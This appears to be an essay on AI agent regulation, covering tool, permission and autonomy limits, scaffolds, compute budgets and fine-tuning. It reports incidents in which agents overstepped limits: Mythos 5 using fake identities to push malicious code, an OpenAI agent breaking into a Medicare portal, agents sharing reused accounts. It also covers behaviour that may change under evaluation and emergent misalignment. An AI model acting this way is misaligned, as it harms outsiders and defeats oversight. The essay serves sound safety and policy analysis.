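A scope statement can limit an agent's tools, permissions and autonomy, which people often treat as one thing. Tools determine what the agent can connect to, such as a file store, a bank account or the internet. Permissions determine what it may do there, such as read files but not delete them. Autonomy is how far it can go before it needs a person's approval.

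Suppose a small firm connects a bookkeeping agent to its bank account. The agent is only allowed to read transactions, and it works overnight without anyone approving its steps. If the owner lets it pay bills, its permissions widen, but it still connects to the same account and works just as independently. If the owner then insists on confirming every payment, the agent has less autonomy but the same connection and permissions. A scope statement that listed only "access to the bank account" would omit both the permission to pay and the need for the owner's confirmation.

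The distinction affects how risky an agent looks. Judging by actions alone, Hsu and colleagues rate a fully autonomous, read-only agent as less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. They add that access to sensitive data can considerably raise the read-only agent's risk.

### Writing tool access as a limit

The simplest limit is a permission list. Hsu and colleagues sort an agent's possible actions into twelve classes, mostly by how hard they are to undo. Reading, analysing and drafting come at the safe end, followed by changes to internal records, messages to outsiders, payments and regulatory filings. The last two classes are changing access rights and creating or empowering other agents, because these increase what the agent can do next. Each deployment has a list of permitted and prohibited classes.

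Whether an action can be reversed is a sensible basis for limiting it, because an assessor can often judge this without predicting the model's behaviour. For example, a payment is equally hard to recover whichever model sent it.

A list restrains an agent only if something enforces it. Hsu and colleagues describe a bank whose policy gives an agent read-only access, but the agent's login also allows it to write. In practice, the login determines what the agent can do. A scope statement should therefore describe what the agent's login allows as well as its instructions.

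Other limits apply to the agent's surroundings. A sandbox is a computing environment that isolates a program from other systems. Network rules specify which addresses the agent may contact, and spending caps limit its payments. An agent limited to $500 per payment could still spend $240,000 in eight hours by making one payment a minute. Hsu and colleagues therefore list limits on both the size and the rate of transactions.

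General tools are harder to control with a permission list. With a command line, an agent can run any program its account allows, including programs it writes itself. With a browser, it can use every website where its user is logged in, so a list with the single entry "browser" might allow it to send email, order furniture and change someone's pension contributions. For such tools, the useful limits are on which accounts are logged in, which files the agent can open and which addresses it can reach.

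Even a short list of addresses may allow more than its author intended. A coding agent often needs a software-sharing site for downloads, but the same site lets visitors post messages and propose changes to other people's programs. Permissions that don't look alarming alone can also create risks together. For example, an agent that can read customer files and send email can leak the files. Hsu and colleagues give a similar example in which one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it. No single agent can do all of this, so an assessor has to test the agents together.

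Some companies do not fix the list of tools in advance. According to Hsu and colleagues, the payments company Stripe connects one agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools. They propose that such platforms make forbidden actions unavailable in software, rather than only prohibiting them, and record what each session could access. An assessor can then test the overall limit on what the agent can do, without testing every tool.

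### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have ranked automation by level for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely controlling undersea equipment, and cites the levels of driving automation as proof that such a scale can serve as a basis for regulation.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user. Hsu and colleagues use five tiers, T0 to T4, defined partly by who takes over when the agent cannot continue. The table pairs the closest levels from the two scales, though they match only roughly.

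| Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Hsu and colleagues: the agent's tier |
|---|---|
| No equivalent | T0: the agent only reads or suggests |
| Operator: the user directs the work and the agent helps on demand | T1: a person starts each action |
| Collaborator: user and agent share the work, and the user can take over at any point | T2: the agent carries out several steps, and a person approves every material action |
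| Consultant: the agent leads but asks for the user's expertise and preferences | Between T2 and T3 |
| Approver: the agent involves the user only when it fails, meets a high risk or needs approval | T3: the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard |
| Observer: the user can watch the agent and switch it off | T4: nobody approves actions as they happen, and software blocks those outside the limits |

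A regulator would have to say which autonomy scale it meant, because different scales use the same words for different levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng and colleagues' scale with an earlier one by Morris and colleagues. The role names in the earlier scale describe the AI, and "AI as a consultant" helps only when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant and the agent is in charge of the work. A contract that allowed "consultant-level autonomy" could mean either arrangement.

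*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) offers another five-level scale, based on how authority is divided between people and AI. That approach would suit a scope statement because a company can write down who has authority to accept a change, though this would not show whether that person exercises it.

Hsu and colleagues classify an agent as T2 only if the approval log shows that reviewers take time over their decisions and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If reviewers accept everything by reflex, the agent counts as T3, even though the software still requires them to click to approve. An agent can therefore move up a tier without anyone changing the model or any settings.

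They also question the assumption that a human check always makes an agent safer. People who supervise a competent machine tend to become slow and disengaged, so a well-designed T4 agent with a tested way to stop safely may be less dangerous than a T3 agent that hands a problem to someone who has stopped paying attention. Lowering an agent's autonomy is therefore another way of narrowing its scope that may not reduce risk.

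Autonomy in all these scales is a choice by the people who build or deploy the agent. The length of task that a model can complete is instead a measure of capability. The evaluation organisation METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person nearly five hours, though the model itself might run for much less time. A company could give that model no autonomy, or could let a far weaker one answer customers unsupervised all weekend.

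A limit in hours therefore needs to specify whether it counts the model's running time or the time a person would take to do the same work. Two hours of unattended running is easy to time, but a faster model will do more work in those two hours, and more may go wrong before anyone checks. A limit on the number or kind of actions between reviews would be more consistent when the model changes.

### How autonomy widens in use

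The best public data on how much freedom people give agents come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, in the coding agent Claude Code and through the interface that other companies use to build on Anthropic's models.

Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can approve everything automatically. Among people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions the figure had passed 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops.)

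Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how people supervise agents. Newcomers check each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. This interpretation seems plausible. The experienced users' approach may be good enough for most programming, because a programmer can undo a bad edit. It would be a poor way to supervise payments, where the user may step in after the money has gone.

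The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. The increase was steady across model releases, whereas Anthropic would have expected a jump at each release if better models had been the only cause. Anthropic concludes that models could already handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

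These figures do not isolate the effect of experience. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, and those who disliked the agent may have left. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled. But the data strongly suggest that an agent's autonomy can widen without a new model. A regulator that required reassessment only when a new version was released would miss a customer who permanently switched off the approval prompts between releases.

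Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls made through its developer interface. It estimated that 73% had some form of human involvement and that 0.8%, or about 8,000, were irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. Claude itself made these classifications, and Anthropic cannot see whether a customer reviews the results later or whether an apparent financial trade was only a simulation.

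When permission prompts are frequent, people can stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* puts the approval rate for permission prompts at 93%. That rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because a good agent would mostly propose acceptable actions. It would be worrying if reviewers approved unacceptable actions at the same rate.

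Users who tire of permission prompts can run the agent in a sandbox, but they must then configure each new capability. They can also switch off all permission checks, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. Anthropic's auto mode is a compromise that replaces most human approvals with automated checks. The programmer Simon Willison considers it better than constant prompts, but noted in August 2026 that it would have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidents, since an attacker can keep trying until an instruction gets through.

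A scope statement that requires "approval of every step" leaves unclear whether a program may give that approval, as in auto mode. If a regulator means approval by a person, the statement should specify it. A provider that wants to use automated approval should have to show how many bad actions the automation lets through.

### When an agent leaves its own scope

An agent can go beyond its scope while carrying out an ordinary instruction, without anyone having decided that it should. The comparison with drugs fails here, because a doctor who prescribes a drug off-label has decided to go beyond its approved use.

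When an agent goes outside its limits, that is not strictly an expansion of scope, because nobody has changed the system or its conditions of use. A requirement to seek approval cannot prevent it, because no company will apply for approval of it beforehand. It does count against the existing approval, which assumed that the agent would stay inside its limits.

A driverless car is a closer comparison than a drug because it too can leave the conditions it was built for, such as when it drives into fog. Unlike the car, an agent may search for a way around a restriction because the restriction blocks its task.

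In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of the 122 runs, which covered seven models, agents acted against real people and organisations on the live internet, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. The report gives a total of 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused. The institute has found no resulting harm.

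The institute had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. No agent broke out of its sandbox. If scope covers only which tools an agent may use, Mythos 5 stayed within it, since internet access was allowed. The problem was what it did on the internet, and nobody had written down a limit on that. The institute had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not previously been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

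The institute also cites the difficulty of the task and a faulty prompt that, in some runs, made the task seem impossible to complete by the intended route. Yet agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. The institute also says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. This is a good argument for recertification, because the same permission had stayed in place for more capable models.

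Agents also expanded one another's access. One left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts it had created. Later agents found these instructions and used them. They had started with the same official permissions as the other agents, but could now use accounts that no human had given them.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in nine of its 43 runs, and stresses that the safeguards used on its public models were off. Anthropic blamed the model as well as the setting, calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reported. In its first public response, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking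 during testing* (2026), Anthropic had called for a broader conversation about how to test increasingly capable agents safely.

One possible excuse is that the model thought the people were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this by replaying the situation in simulation at the institute. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds did not support that conclusion. It also kept attacking in situations where, when asked separately, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Six of the seven models tested showed this mismatch between answers and actions, although for three of them it was no longer clear when the question was only whether the person was real. With an instruction not to attack in its working notes, Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

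This weakens one kind of evidence for a scope statement. A provider might show that its model can explain its limits and answer every question about them correctly. Järviniemi and colleagues' results suggest that such answers do little to predict what the same model will do several hours into a difficult task, so testers have to observe it during such tasks.

The newer Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in these replays, but it also reasoned more often that it might be under evaluation, which Järviniemi and colleagues think may partly explain the improvement. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about how much of the better behaviour in newer models comes from training and how much from awareness of being tested. If such awareness matters a lot, an agent could pass its tests and still act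 outside its scope in ordinary use.

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into an Australian government statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed these events from documents tabled in parliament.

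The portal let people look up statistics. OpenAI told the government that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public page, without a password. Permission to read websites had in effect allowed the model to run commands on someone else's computer. The company found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or login details.

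The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI explains that the access took place during training and evaluation, accepts that it was unauthorised, and apologises, including for its response. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs, but did not email the agency responsible until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised that response.

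Neither case involved a product on sale, and the institute saw no clear sign of similar conduct outside testing. The rate of nine runs in 43 is therefore not a forecast for customers, who use models with more safeguards and mostly on easier tasks. But a scope that took effect only once a product was sold would have covered neither agent. These incidents seem to make Carpenter and Ezell's question of whether approval should begin before deployment more urgent.

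Some testing already takes place at that stage. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI gave the model simulated hacking challenges with its cyberattack filters switched off. According to *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (UK AISI, 2026), the model made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. A newer version may therefore be worse at staying within limits than the one it replaces, even if it is better at the task.

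### Testing the coding agent's limits

The invented scope statement for a coding agent lets it read and change files in one company's repository and run tests in a sealed environment, with no access to the internet or to live customer systems. Most of these limits are clear, but the permission to change files leaves a gap. Many repositories contain files that control how other machines build and release the software, and some of those machines run a proposed change before anyone has approved it. If such a machine has internet access, the agent can reach the internet through it. The statement would have to bar the agent from changing those files or require the build machines to be sealed as well.

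The evidence has to come from the same closed conditions, since an agent that did well while looking up answers online may do worse without them. Someone also has to check that the conditions really are closed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. As with the bank's read-only policy, the written limit did not match what the system allowed.

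The company can monitor this limit by logging file changes and attempted connections, if the log identifies which agent acted. The provider sees less, because it receives the model's requests to use tools but cannot tell from them whether the customer's sandbox is sealed. The main strength of a limit on tools is enforcement, because a blocked connection stays blocked even if the agent misunderstands its instructions, reasons its way past them or follows instructions from an outsider, unless it finds a flaw in the barrier.

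The autonomy line allows up to two hours of unattended work on each task and requires an engineer's approval before any change enters the main code. Because the time limit applies to each task separately, an agent could finish one task, start another and work unattended all night. A limit on the total time between human reviews would prevent this.

To support the line, a provider would need evaluation runs of at least two hours with the same tools, and evidence about the engineers as well as the agent. Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally slipping in proposals that are wrong but harmless, to see whether reviewers catch them. A company would need to do this quite often, because if its engineers caught 18 of 20 planted mistakes, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%.

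The company can easily log how long the agent runs and when engineers approve its changes, but it is harder to log how carefully they read them. Very fast approvals and a long absence of rejections would be warning signs. Software can stop the agent after two hours and lock the main code until an engineer approves a change, but it cannot make the engineer read it. If the agent proposed 40 changes a day and each took ten minutes to read properly, reviewing them would take nearly seven hours. The company could leave engineers enough time for review by capping the number of proposals, but it would lose some of the speed for which it bought the agent.

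## Scaffolding, computing budget and fine-tuning

The scope statement for the coding agent also fixes its scaffold, its token budget and its weights. A better scaffold, a bigger budget or extra training could make the same model a far more capable agent, even if the company obeyed every limit on tools and approvals.

### Gains after the original training

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure such gains. It reviews techniques that developers apply after the original training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, prompting it to reason step by step, or generating many solutions and picking the best.

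The gains a technique produces on different tests are hard to compare, since five extra points in mathematics may mean more than five in reading. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each gain into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. If a model trained with compute C performs as well with the technique as a model trained with compute C′ does without it, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

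One of their examples is Toolformer, a small model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to a more than 20-fold increase in training compute. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% of the compute used in Toolformer's original training.

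Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and several had gains above 20. But the gain depended heavily on the test. Fine-tuning a model on human examples and preferences produced a gain of more than 3,900 for following instructions but no gain on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues estimated these gains from published results, without running experiments, and had little confidence in any single estimate.

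Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came later. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates their compute-equivalent gain at roughly 10, with a range of 1 to 100. That figure combines the effects of extra training and longer thinking, so a regulator deciding whether a new scaffold counts as an expansion needs a comparison in which the weights stay the same.

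### The same model in a different scaffold

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a recent paper from ARC Prize, compares how Astra performed with two scaffolds (which many researchers call harnesses). The model played unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules it had to work out for itself. The Standard scaffold is deliberately minimal and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter scaffold also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

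| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Suppose a regulator had approved Astra based on its results with the Standard scaffold at high effort, with a cap on spending. A deployer that switched to the Provider Adapter would raise the score from 54.8% to 99.9% and cut the cost by more than half. The weights and effort setting would stay the same, and the deployer would remain under the spending cap. A token cap would probably not help either, because the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved with both scaffolds. The switch would count as an expansion only if the scope statement named the scaffold or described how it handles the model's memory.

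These games have fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize warns that they do not represent the complexity of the real world. CORE-Bench Hard is closer to ordinary work. An agent gets the code behind a published scientific paper and has to reproduce the results. The benchmark is part of the project described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, in which Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs costing about $40,000.

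The leaderboard's team had tested models on CORE-Bench Hard with its own scaffold, CORE-Agent. In December 2025 the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the team that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code. The leaderboard's pages for *CORE-Agent* and *Claude Code* give these scores and costs:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2%, $169 | 77.8%, $87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4%, $92 | 62.2%, $68 |
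| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3%, $100 | 46.7%, $66 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1%, $412 | 42.2%, $332 |

Each figure comes from a single run, and the CORE-Agent figures for the two Sonnet models come from a higher reasoning setting. With Claude Code, Opus 4.5 nearly doubled its CORE-Agent score at about half the cost, while the older Opus 4.1 scored lower. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the team says it does not know why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

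Comparisons between well-developed scaffolds usually find much smaller effects. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding scaffolds and, unlike most researchers, also repeated runs without changing anything. Swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of about as many tasks as rerunning the same one. On their larger set of software tasks, eight of twelve differences between two scaffolds were within 5 percentage points. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether an agent solved a task, while the choice of model explained 2.7%. Token use varied far more. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found a 40-fold gap in tokens per solved task among three scaffolds whose pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points.

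Even Opus 4.5 did not always benefit from Claude Code. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Claude Code with a very simple scaffold on METR's own tasks. When METR resampled its data many times, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples, about what would be expected if the two scaffolds performed equally well.

These results are compatible if a scaffold matters most when it removes something that was limiting the model. Astra lost its hidden reasoning between requests in one scaffold and kept it in the other. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) produced a similar effect on purpose by giving a model very little room for its working text. A scaffold that shortened old tool results and intervened when work stalled raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. One of Liu and Han's exceptions also fits this explanation.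 A Qwen model scored 8 to 9 points lower in the scaffold OpenCode, which did not continue answers that had hit a length limit.

This makes it awkward to limit the scaffold by name. Liu and Han cite a finding that popular coding scaffolds have more than two releases a day, so reassessing every release would mean over 700 reassessments a year. They also cite a finding that 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold brought no significant gain on a fixed model, so most of those reassessments would be wasted. A scope statement could instead describe the features that seem to matter, such as what information the model keeps between steps, how many copies run at once and whether it gets feedback when an answer is wrong. The provider would report changes to those features but not routine releases.

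### Larger computing budgets

Raising a computing budget takes less skill than building a scaffold, because the user may only have to change a setting and pay more. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on simulated attacks that required many linked steps. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. The gains showed no sign of levelling off and required no special expertise from the operator.

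The benefit of a larger computing budget depends on the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same simple scaffold and far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from the top of the usual range to this larger amount.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
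|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks show small gains partly because their usual budgets are already large. On HealthBench, by contrast, performance levelled off within a tiny budget. The scoring also somewhat overstates the models' performance, because they could submit many answers and McFadyen and colleagues counted the best one, even when the model had no way to identify it.

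Repeated attempts help more when the model learns whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 25 points when the model received this feedback and 9 points when it did not. Someone breaking into a computer often gets such feedback automatically, because a login either works or fails, while a patient asking about a rash may get none for weeks. The same increase in computing budget could therefore make a model much more useful for attacks but only slightly more useful for medical advice.

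The results for hacking support this. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI also found that agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. A tester who stopped at 2.5 million tokens would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't do those tasks.

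More compute does not always help, though. METR gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, and the preliminary result barely changed. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that a much larger budget made a negligible difference to one model's performance on a set of hacking challenges, possibly because the model used the extra tokens unproductively. Kapoor and colleagues found that accuracy was the same or lower with a higher reasoning setting in 21 of 36 comparisons.

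The coding agent's limit of five million tokens for each task would therefore have some effect, at least on misuse. In AISI's collection of short hacking tasks, models solved around 8% of the tasks only when they had 10 million tokens or more. The provider can easily count tokens and stop the agent at the limit. But users can get around this limit, like the agent's two-hour limit, by splitting one large job into several tasks. The provider could instead cap the total tokens an account uses on related work, but judging which work is related is much harder than counting tokens.

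The limit of one copy at a time is easier to apply, but its value also varies. McFadyen and colleagues divided a fixed number of tokens among ten independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeded was 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 42% for a single long attempt. On FrontierMath the improvement was under 3 percentage points.

### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning can add a skill to a model. Toolformer learned to use tools this way, and Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. EU guidelines normally treat whoever modifies a model as its new provider once the modification uses a third of that compute. A law firm could therefore make a model much better at drafting its contracts while staying far below the EU threshold.

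A model's skill can also depend on a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite experiments in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when researchers moved them to another. An assessor who tested such a model only in a scaffold it wasn't fine-tuned on could badly underestimate its skill.

Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards. Models learn to refuse dangerous requests largely through training, so further training can erode those refusals. Someone may do this deliberately, or a company may do it by accident while training a model to be more obliging to customers. Tests of refusals on the original weights are therefore weak evidence about a tuned version, even if the tuning data had nothing to do with dangerous subjects. Fine-tuning doesn't affect filters that run outside the model, but these work only when people reach the model through a system that includes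 them.

The least expected effect is that training a model on something narrow can change its behaviour broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced the effect by fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, a model with downloadable weights, on risky financial data. The share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and the model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then tried to repair the model by adjusting its internal activity towards honesty as it answered. Honesty recovered completely, but more than 20% of answers were still misaligned.

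Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the damage varied from question to question, so a short test could miss it. They tried different training schedules for one narrow task, but none left the model better behaved overall while teaching it the task as well. The model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training helped to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. If that holds more widely, an assessor might be able to identify which questions to focus on before anyone tunes the model.

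A scope statement therefore cannot rely on the subject of the tuning data to determine which tests to repeat. A bank that tuned an assistant on its own investment advice would also have to retest it on any questions about health, law and personal conflicts that it might receive. Checking only the financial answers would miss the kind of change that Betley and colleagues described.

### Tuning on the provider's servers and elsewhere

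Some providers let customers fine-tune a model through an interface while the weights stay on the provider's servers. The provider can then inspect the training data, test the tuned model before the customer uses it, keep its filters in place and switch the model off. This arrangement suits a scope statement that allows tuning "by the deployer, after review". Inspecting the data is probably the weakest of these checks. A reviewer looking for weapons instructions might see nothing wrong with a file of reckless investment tips, yet fine-tuning on that kind of data made Llama misaligned. Testing the tuned model on a wide range of subjects would be more reliable, but a large bank could afford it more easily than a small shop.

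Anyone who downloads the weights can tune them on their own machines, usually without the provider seeing it, and can leave out the provider's filters. A limit such as "no tuning after approval" would be clear, and law-abiding companies would follow it, but it could not stop anyone else. A regulator deciding whether to approve the release of weights would have to assume that someone would tune them and ask how dangerous the result could be.

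Weights can change without any tuning by the customer. Kapoor and colleagues found that the hosting company Together AI began serving a newer version of DeepSeek's R1 model under the same name on the day it came out. Another service, OpenRouter, could send one request to a lower-precision copy of a model and the next to a higher-precision copy. A deployer might therefore leave its approved scope without doing anything. The digital fingerprint in the coding agent's scope statement would reveal a swap only if the hosting company had to report the fingerprint of the weights it was running.

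### Approving a model for any scaffold

The main alternative is to leave scaffolds, budgets and tuning out of the scope statement. Testers would use a strong scaffold, a large budget and suitable fine-tuning to try to reach the most the model could do, which evaluators call full elicitation. The regulator would add a safety margin for improvements not yet found. If the model stayed below the danger threshold even with the margin, deployers could use it with any scaffold, including new ones.

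Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer" of this kind in 2023, with protective measures starting at a lower level of capability than the one considered hazardous. The EU has moved in a similar direction with the safety chapter of its *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk but does not cover AI systems. Signatories accept that they will often need methods at least as good as the state of the art. A model safety framework that METR (2025) drafted to fit the Code includes appropriate safety margins, as well as state-of-the-art elicitation to keep testers from underestimating a model. It also sets points during development and deployment at which a company must evaluate the model again, so the margin does not make approval permanent.

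This approach has an advantage over limits on scaffolds and budgets because it does not depend on monitoring deployers, so it would work for downloaded weights and even stolen ones. It also suits the risk of deliberate misuse, where the regulator mainly needs to know the most an attacker could get the model to do.

A model's distance below danger thresholds is much weaker evidence that a product does its job well than that it is safe. Vats and Golev found that each scaffold had its own pattern of failures, which appeared with both models they tested. A hospital that replaced its scaffold might therefore see new kinds of mistakes even if the model stayed far below every danger threshold, so it would still need evidence about the scaffold it used.

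### How close testers get to the maximum

Full elicitation assumes that testers can find roughly the most a model can do. The CORE-Bench episode casts doubt on this, because the people who got 42% from Opus 4.5 specialise in evaluating agents. They learned of the much better result within about a week of publishing their own. When they checked the grading by hand, they found that it had marked eight correct answers as wrong and that one task was impossible. Fixing these errors raised the score from 78% to 95%. The team noticed the problems only because a capable agent had solved tasks in ways the graders had not expected.

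McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a conservative lower bound because they used simple methods that other laboratories could repeat. All ten models they examined on AISI's short hacking challenges were still improving when they reached the budget limit of 50 million tokens. AISI is trying to define a minimum informative budget, the point at which extra tokens no longer let a model solve harder tasks. That would be a sensible stopping rule, but a plateau may only mean that the scaffold is limiting the model, and giving the same scaffold more tokens cannot rule out that a better one would improve the results.

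METR's comparison supports a more optimistic view. Neither Claude Code nor Codex significantly outperformed METR's general scaffolds, although companies had put a great deal of work into both. Testers may therefore get close to a model's maximum performance on familiar software tasks, where many people have already looked for improvements. This assumption is much less safe for new kinds of task or newly released models.

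### Forecasting later gains

A margin also has to cover improvements made after the tests. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports an informal estimate by Anthropic that techniques applied after the original training improve efficiency about threefold each year. At that rate, a model approved for two years would need a margin equivalent to nine times its training compute, and one approved for three years would need 27 times.

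Gains arrive less evenly than that. Epoch AI's central estimate is that one innovation, reasoning models, brought a tenfold gain, equal to more than two years of progress at the threefold rate. Epoch AI also says it is hard to predict how much reasoning will help on a particular benchmark. A regulator that set one margin for everything could easily make it too large for medical conversations and too small for hacking.

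An approved model may also become more capable when another company releases a better one that can design scaffolds for it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), the small model GPT-5.4-mini gained more from scaffolds designed by stronger models than from its own. As tokens get cheaper, a small criminal group may be able to afford computing budgets that only a government could afford at the time of approval.

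AISI is working on ways to use runs with small computing budgets to predict the results of runs with larger ones, but treats the problem as unsolved. Developers' published plans have not filled this gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 25% for how it accounted for later improvements. The developer wrote that "we incorporate this uncertainty into our assessments" but did not state the size of its margin. Without that figure, regulators and customers cannot check whether later improvements have used up the margin.

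Short approvals would reduce the problem, because it is easier to forecast six months ahead than three years. At the threefold rate, a six-month approval would need a margin of only about 1.7. Short approvals would not help with weights that people had already downloaded, since those copies could still be used after the approval expired.

### Useful models near the threshold

A margin large enough to be safe may exclude models that people want. Suppose a regulator refused general approval to any model that could reliably carry out attacks taking an expert 20 hours. AISI's estimate for the most capable models was about 14 hours at 50 million tokens, so any margin above 43% would rule them out. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens had multiplied the estimate by seven. To cover another sevenfold increase, the regulator would have to refuse every model with an estimate above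 about three hours. That would probably exclude many models that companies use for ordinary programming.

Some models have no room for a margin. Fable 5 would presumably fail a test of the model alone because it could help a malicious user with biology, yet the public can use it behind its filters. A regulator that considered only the weights would have to ban Fable 5 or raise the threshold until it meant very little.

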